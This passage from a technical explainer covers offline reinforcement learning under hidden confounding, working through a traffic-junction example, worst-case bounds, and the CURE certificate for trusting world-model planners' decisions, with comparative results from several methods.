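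In practice, Pace and colleagues train a few models with hidden variables, varying their architectures and starting assumptions. These models may not include the worlds that matter, and the recordings don't determine the right λ. Still, the measure worked as intended in a simulation of sepsis treatment where the patient's diabetes status was available to the doctor but not to the learner. It did not shrink with more data, it rose with the strength of the confounding, and it was highest for the one treatment that the hidden diagnosis confounded.

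They also used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and hid 14 variables, such as age and diagnosis, from the learner. Their method scored 62.2, compared with 59.3 for Conservative Q-learning, which is pessimistic only about scarce data. When they hid nothing, the scores were 67.6 and 68.2, a difference within the margin of error. All these scores are estimates from the records, since no patient received the learned treatments.

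*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends conservative objectives for gaps in the data and causal adjustment for confounding. Where adjustment is impossible, it suggests reporting the range of values consistent with the data.

### What confounded recordings still establish

That range is easy to work out for the junction. The recordings show what happened in the 500 approaches where drivers moved, and the light turned green in 450 of them. They show nothing about what moving would have led to in the other 500. If q is the unknown share of waiting drivers who would have met a green light by moving, then

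P(green | do(forward)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q = 0.45 + 0.5q

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the probability lies between 0.45 and 0.95, and moving forward is worth between −0.65 and 0.85. A planner that assumes the worst will wait, which is worth 0 for certain. More recordings from the same drivers would not narrow the range, because its width equals the share of drivers who waited.

The cautious Atari learner of Li and colleagues uses the same calculation. For a single step, its lower bound on an action's value is

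P(action) × average observed reward + P(other actions) × lowest possible reward

which at the junction gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.65. The caution builds up over several steps. If the demonstrator takes the planner's action half the time, the chance of getting through ten steps without invoking a worst case is only about one in a thousand. Pace and colleagues object that bounds from related methods are often too wide to be useful in long tasks.

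A cautious policy can still act and perform well. In the game Gopher, the demonstrator protected its carrots by following the gopher's movements underground. Li and colleagues' learner could not see the tunnels, so it stayed near the centre and moved only when the gopher dug its way out. The learner scored 7,327 points, compared with the demonstrator's 5,481.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If moving never makes a green light less likely, the 50 waiting drivers who met a green light would have met one by moving too, which raises the lower limit from 0.45 to 0.5. Another option is to limit how strongly the hidden information could have affected the drivers. Suppose it changed their probability of moving by at most a factor Γ. In the worst case, the drivers who moved and met a red light had been Γ times less likely to move than those who met a green one, so each red case stands for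 Γ times as many approaches. The lower limit is then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05Γ)

for Γ up to 11, where it reaches 0.45. The true factor is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, for which the formula gives 0.5.

| What the planner assumes | P(green \| do(forward)) | Value of moving | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 to 0.95 | −0.65 to 0.85 | wait |
| Moving never makes green less likely | 0.50 to 0.95 | −0.50 to 0.85 | wait |
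| Γ is at most 4 | 0.69 to 0.95 | 0.08 to 0.85 | move |
| The light ignores the car | 0.50 | −0.50 | wait |

The third assumption is false at this junction and leads the planner to move. Any Γ below 4.5 would also lead it to move, and no one could tell from the recordings that such a value is too low.

The choice also depends on how the planner handles risk. Compared with the best choice, waiting could lose as much as 0.85 and moving at most 0.65. A planner that minimises its largest possible regret would therefore move, while a worst-case planner with the same evidence would wait. Neither rule is a mistake, though at this junction the first loses 0.5 per approach.

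Qu and colleagues build knowledge about the direction of an effect into training. Their driving planner includes a network that predicts the probability of a collision. In recordings, hard braking tends to accompany danger, so the network could learn that braking causes collisions. During training, they copy each recorded action sequence, add extra braking, and penalise the network if it predicts more risk for the copy than for the original. The penalty changes only the collision network, because training could otherwise reduce it by altering the dynamics model so that the original sequence looked more dangerous. The rule could mislead a planner when a lorry is following too closely, since braking can then cause a collision.

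### CURE's regret bound

If the model receives everything that influenced the recorded actions, the remaining problem is scarce data, and engineers have to choose a remedy. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CURE for making this choice. It applies to world models that generate a video for each candidate action for the planner to score.

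Let x be the scene and π_b the behaviour policy. For a planner that chooses action a with probability π(a | x), define the weight

α_π(x, a) = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)

A weight of 20 means that the planner takes the action 20 times as often as the behaviour policy did. Let û be the predicted value of an action, û_π the predicted value of following the planner, a\* the best action and π\* the planner that always takes it. Then

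regret ≤ ε × ‖α_π\* − α_π‖ + average of [û(x, a\*) − û_π(x)]

Here ‖·‖ is the root mean square over the training data, and ε is the root mean square of the model's error after subtracting the part shared by all actions. The first term covers the model's errors, which matter more if the two planners differ on actions that rarely appear in the data. The second term is the loss that the model predicts from not taking the best action.

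Nobody knows the best action in advance, so the bound can't be computed directly. CURE instead compares the planner with each fixed action b:

certificate for b = average of [û_π(x) − û(x, b)] − ε̂ × ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖

The hats mark estimates, and α̂_b is the weight for a planner that always takes b. Kim and colleagues estimate the model's error by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of recordings held back from training. The model passes if the certificate exceeds −τ for every b, where τ is a loss the engineer will tolerate. The planner can use a single-scene version to identify which individual decisions to trust.

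In a hypothetical example of how support affects the choice, a planner has two actions. The model predicts that the unusual one is better by 0.4, with an estimated error of 0.05, so the planner always takes it.

| Share of recordings with the unusual action | Deduction for possible error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 0.5% | 0.71 | −0.31 |

The predicted gain is the same in every row, but with a share of 0.5% the data is too thin to back it up.

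### Reweighting, more rollouts or new data

CURE trains three versions of the model and checks the certificate of each. The first is the standard model. The second is trained with more weight on rare actions, so that it learns all actions about equally well. For the third, CURE trains the second version further, with weights that match the planner's choices.

The weights come from ADIGen, a method that the same four researchers had published earlier (Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*). The obvious approach is to estimate π_b and divide by it, but this is unstable. With ten actions and a target that treats them equally, an action with a share of 0.5% should get a weight of 0.1 / 0.005 = 20, and mistaking its share for 0.25% would double that. ADIGen trains a network α to output the weight directly by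 minimising

average of α² over the recordings − 2 × average of α under the target policy

Let w be the correct weight. The target average equals the recorded average of wα, so the expression equals the mean of (α − w)² minus a constant. The expression is therefore smallest when α = w. This technique is called Riesz regression.

ADIGen also trains a preliminary outcome model. For each action, it computes the loss on this model's predicted outcomes, then adds a weighted correction based on the recorded outcomes. The error depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the preliminary model, so it stays small if either is accurate. The original paper proves this, requiring support for the target policy's actions, but reports no experiments. CURE also caps the weights to keep a few rare clips from dominating.

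The certificate then guides the next step:

1. If no version of the model passes, look for actions whose weight exceeds the cap and which the model rates below the planner's choice. The model predicts a gain over these actions that the data can't confirm. Execute them, add the new clips and retrain.
2. If several versions pass, keep the one whose lowest certificate is highest.
3. For each new scene, list the actions whose predicted value is within 2ε̂ of the highest. If only one remains, take it. If any of them has poor support, collect more data. Otherwise, double the number of simulated rollouts per action and the number of well-supported candidates, then check again.

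CURE divides the new clips among actions according to how many each one lacks. With n clips of similar scenes, K actions and a cap of M, each action needs n / (KM) clips. For example, with 10,000 clips, 16 actions and a cap of 20, each action needs about 31, so an action with 10 is short by 21.

### What the certificate achieved

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on kicking a ball in a simulated gust of wind, on a simulated robot arm, and on simulated and real-video versions of Language-Table, a task of pushing blocks around a table. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

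In simulated Language-Table, the certificate passed 22% of decisions. These decisions had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Video quality did not predict good decisions. Selecting the same share by a standard measure of image accuracy gave decisions with a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

The next table gives average regret across four settings. The share of recorded actions that differed from a default action was 0.5% at low support, 5% at partial support and 25% at high support.

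| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New data only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Pessimistic ensemble of ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Most of the gain at low support comes from new data. Without it, CURE's regret there was 0.60. Reweighting everything, whether or not it helped, made decisions worse at high support. The ensemble came fairly close to CURE at low support, but it needed ten models.

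The effect of scoring more candidate actions was largely consistent with Jia and colleagues' analysis. In simulated Language-Table, at partial support, scoring 128 actions instead of 16 cut regret from 0.39 to 0.18 for the model with weights matched to the planner. At low support, the standard model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

The choice of new data also affected regret. With low support and 300 new clips, CURE's rule reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.30. Taking the clips from the original behaviour policy, or from wherever the model was most uncertain, reduced it only to 0.38. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions did almost as well as CURE's rule, at 0.31, because nearly every action lacked data.

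CURE assumes there is no hidden confounding and cannot detect it. At the junction, the model predicts a gain of 0.7 from moving and fits held-back recordings perfectly, so its estimated error is zero. The certificate is therefore 0.7, and CURE approves a decision with a regret of 0.5. Reweighting changes nothing, because the drivers already chose both actions equally often.

### Causal structure combined with caution

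Two earlier methods try to handle confounding and uncertainty together. In 2024, Lin, Ding and colleagues, in *BECAUSE*, combined a causal representation with an uncertainty penalty. Their dynamics model has the form

T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M μ(s′)

where φ and μ are learned descriptions of the current situation and the next state, and the matrix M records which features affect which. Independence tests set most of M's entries to zero. A separate network gives high scores to state-action pairs that are rare in the data, and the planner subtracts this score from the reward at every step.

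Lin and colleagues prove that regret shrinks as the data covers the best policy's actions more fully, and grows with the number of links in M. They report better results than earlier methods on 18 simulated tasks. In one, a cube's colour was correlated with its position during training but not during testing. The method assumes that the causal links are the same in training and testing.

BECAUSE distinguishes hidden variables that influenced the recorded action from hidden variables that affect what happens next. The countdown does both, and if it takes both roles in the paper's reweighting formula, the result is again the conditional prediction of 0.9. The uncertainty penalty wouldn't help much, since moving forward is common in the data.

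A year earlier, *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues) made policies robust to unobserved confounders by breaking up correlations within the state. For example, roads are usually busy by day and empty at night because of people's routines, which the car doesn't observe, so a car trained on such data may fail in heavy traffic at night. The algorithm changes some state variables in the training data, uses a learned causal model to predict what would follow, and trains the policy on the results. This prepares the policy for unfamiliar combinations of state variables, and Ding and colleagues found almost no loss of performance in familiar conditions. The method doesn't help if the causal model is wrong about the action itself, because the generated data would repeat the error, such as the false effect of moving at the junction.

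### A decision procedure

A planner's designer should deal with possible confounding before scarce data, because certificates, ensembles and reweighting can all approve a confounded effect. For each predicted effect that could change the choice of action, the steps are:

1. **Check whether the doubt matters.** Calculate the action's value at both ends of the range that the recordings allow. If moving on red cost only 0.5, moving would be worth between 0.175 and 0.925, so the planner could move without settling the question.
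2. **Use an action-free forecast where independence is certain.** If the designer knows from the wiring, say, that the light ignores cars, the model should predict the light without the action, and the planner should score every action against the same sampled futures.
3. **Add the missing variable where someone can observe it.** At the junction, a camera could read the countdown. The model then needs new recordings that include the readings, with support for both actions at each one.
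4. **Experiment if it is safe.** The planner should choose actions without regard to hidden circumstances and keep all the results.
5. **Otherwise, plan for the worst case.** Choose the action with the highest lower bound, and count an assumption that narrows the range only if there is evidence for it from outside the recordings.

Once confounding is ruled out or corrected, pessimism and CURE's certificate can deal with whatever doubt remains about thinly covered actions.

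Planning for the worst case can also produce useful evidence. At the junction, the cautious planner always waits, which is the safe experiment described earlier. If the results suggest that the light responds to cars, carefully trying to move may be worth the risk.
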